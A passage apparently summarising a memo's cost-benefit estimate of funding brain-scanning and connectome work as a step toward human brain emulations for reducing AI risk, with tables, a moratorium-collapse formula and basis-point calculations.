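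The calculation assumes that advanced AI arrives before the first emulation and that researchers use it to finish the work. Research funded now helps only if its results are still useful then, and according to the memo, AI would probably reproduce most of them quickly. The investor's impact is a share of the estimated number of months that all the field's earlier work would save.

| Years until advanced AI | Emulation spending by then | Share due to the $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
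|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The memo takes 0.3 months, or about nine days. It thinks those days would matter only during a global moratorium on AI development, and only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the first emulation was ready. Let h be the chance per month that the moratorium collapses, T the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and Δ the months saved. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is then roughly

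h × Δ × exp(−h × T).

This is largest when h is 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9 percent. Because the moratorium is unlikely to be exactly that fragile, the memo uses 0.3 percent.

It then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 percent chance that politics would permit a moratorium if they were. Having emulations in time is worth 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points of risk:

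0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points.

Dividing by $0.1 billion gives 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

The two 10 percent figures are guesses. If both were 30 percent, the result would be nine times higher. The result also depends on the amount invested because, according to the memo, the first few million dollars would probably achieve the most. By the memo's estimates, a $10 million investment would yield 1.5 basis points per billion and might be worth making, while $1 billion would yield 0.05 and fall well short.

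For a funder who pays only for scanning, even 0.3 may be too high. In the memo's view, the last obstacle to emulation will be working out how neurons respond and change. Mouse scanning and microscope building would proceed alongside that work without delaying it, so doing them early might save no time. The research that would bring emulation sooner is largely the research with the most spillover.

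The estimate also leaves out the harm from spillover, which the memo calls negligible at about 0.8 days per $100 million, but the benefit is tiny too. If an extra year to prepare for advanced AI lowered the risk by one percentage point (an invented figure), losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 0.22 basis points, seven times the benefit of 0.03 basis points. If scanning had a fifth of the average spillover, it would raise the risk by 0.04 basis points, still slightly more than the benefit. On these numbers, funding maps isn't worthwhile for someone who wants them only as a step towards emulation.

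However, the calculation leaves out the strongest reason for funding the maps, which is that they could help explain how human drives work. It counts only the value of finished emulations, although according to the memo any insights into drives would come long before an emulation. At the illustrative rate for scanning, the $150 million plan would shorten preparation time by about 0.24 days. If a good map of the steering circuits could lower the risk by one percentage point, the plan would need about a 1 in 1,500 chance of success to make up for that loss. It would need a better chance than that to beat other uses of the money.

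The maps would also have to be ready before advanced AI arrives. The White House's recommendations concern the 2028 budget year, which starts in October 2027. If Congress funded Marblestone and Payne's plan then and the work stayed on schedule, the first mouse connectome would be ready in late 2029 and the full set in 2032. If advanced AI arrived by 2030, researchers would have had at most a few months to study one connectome.
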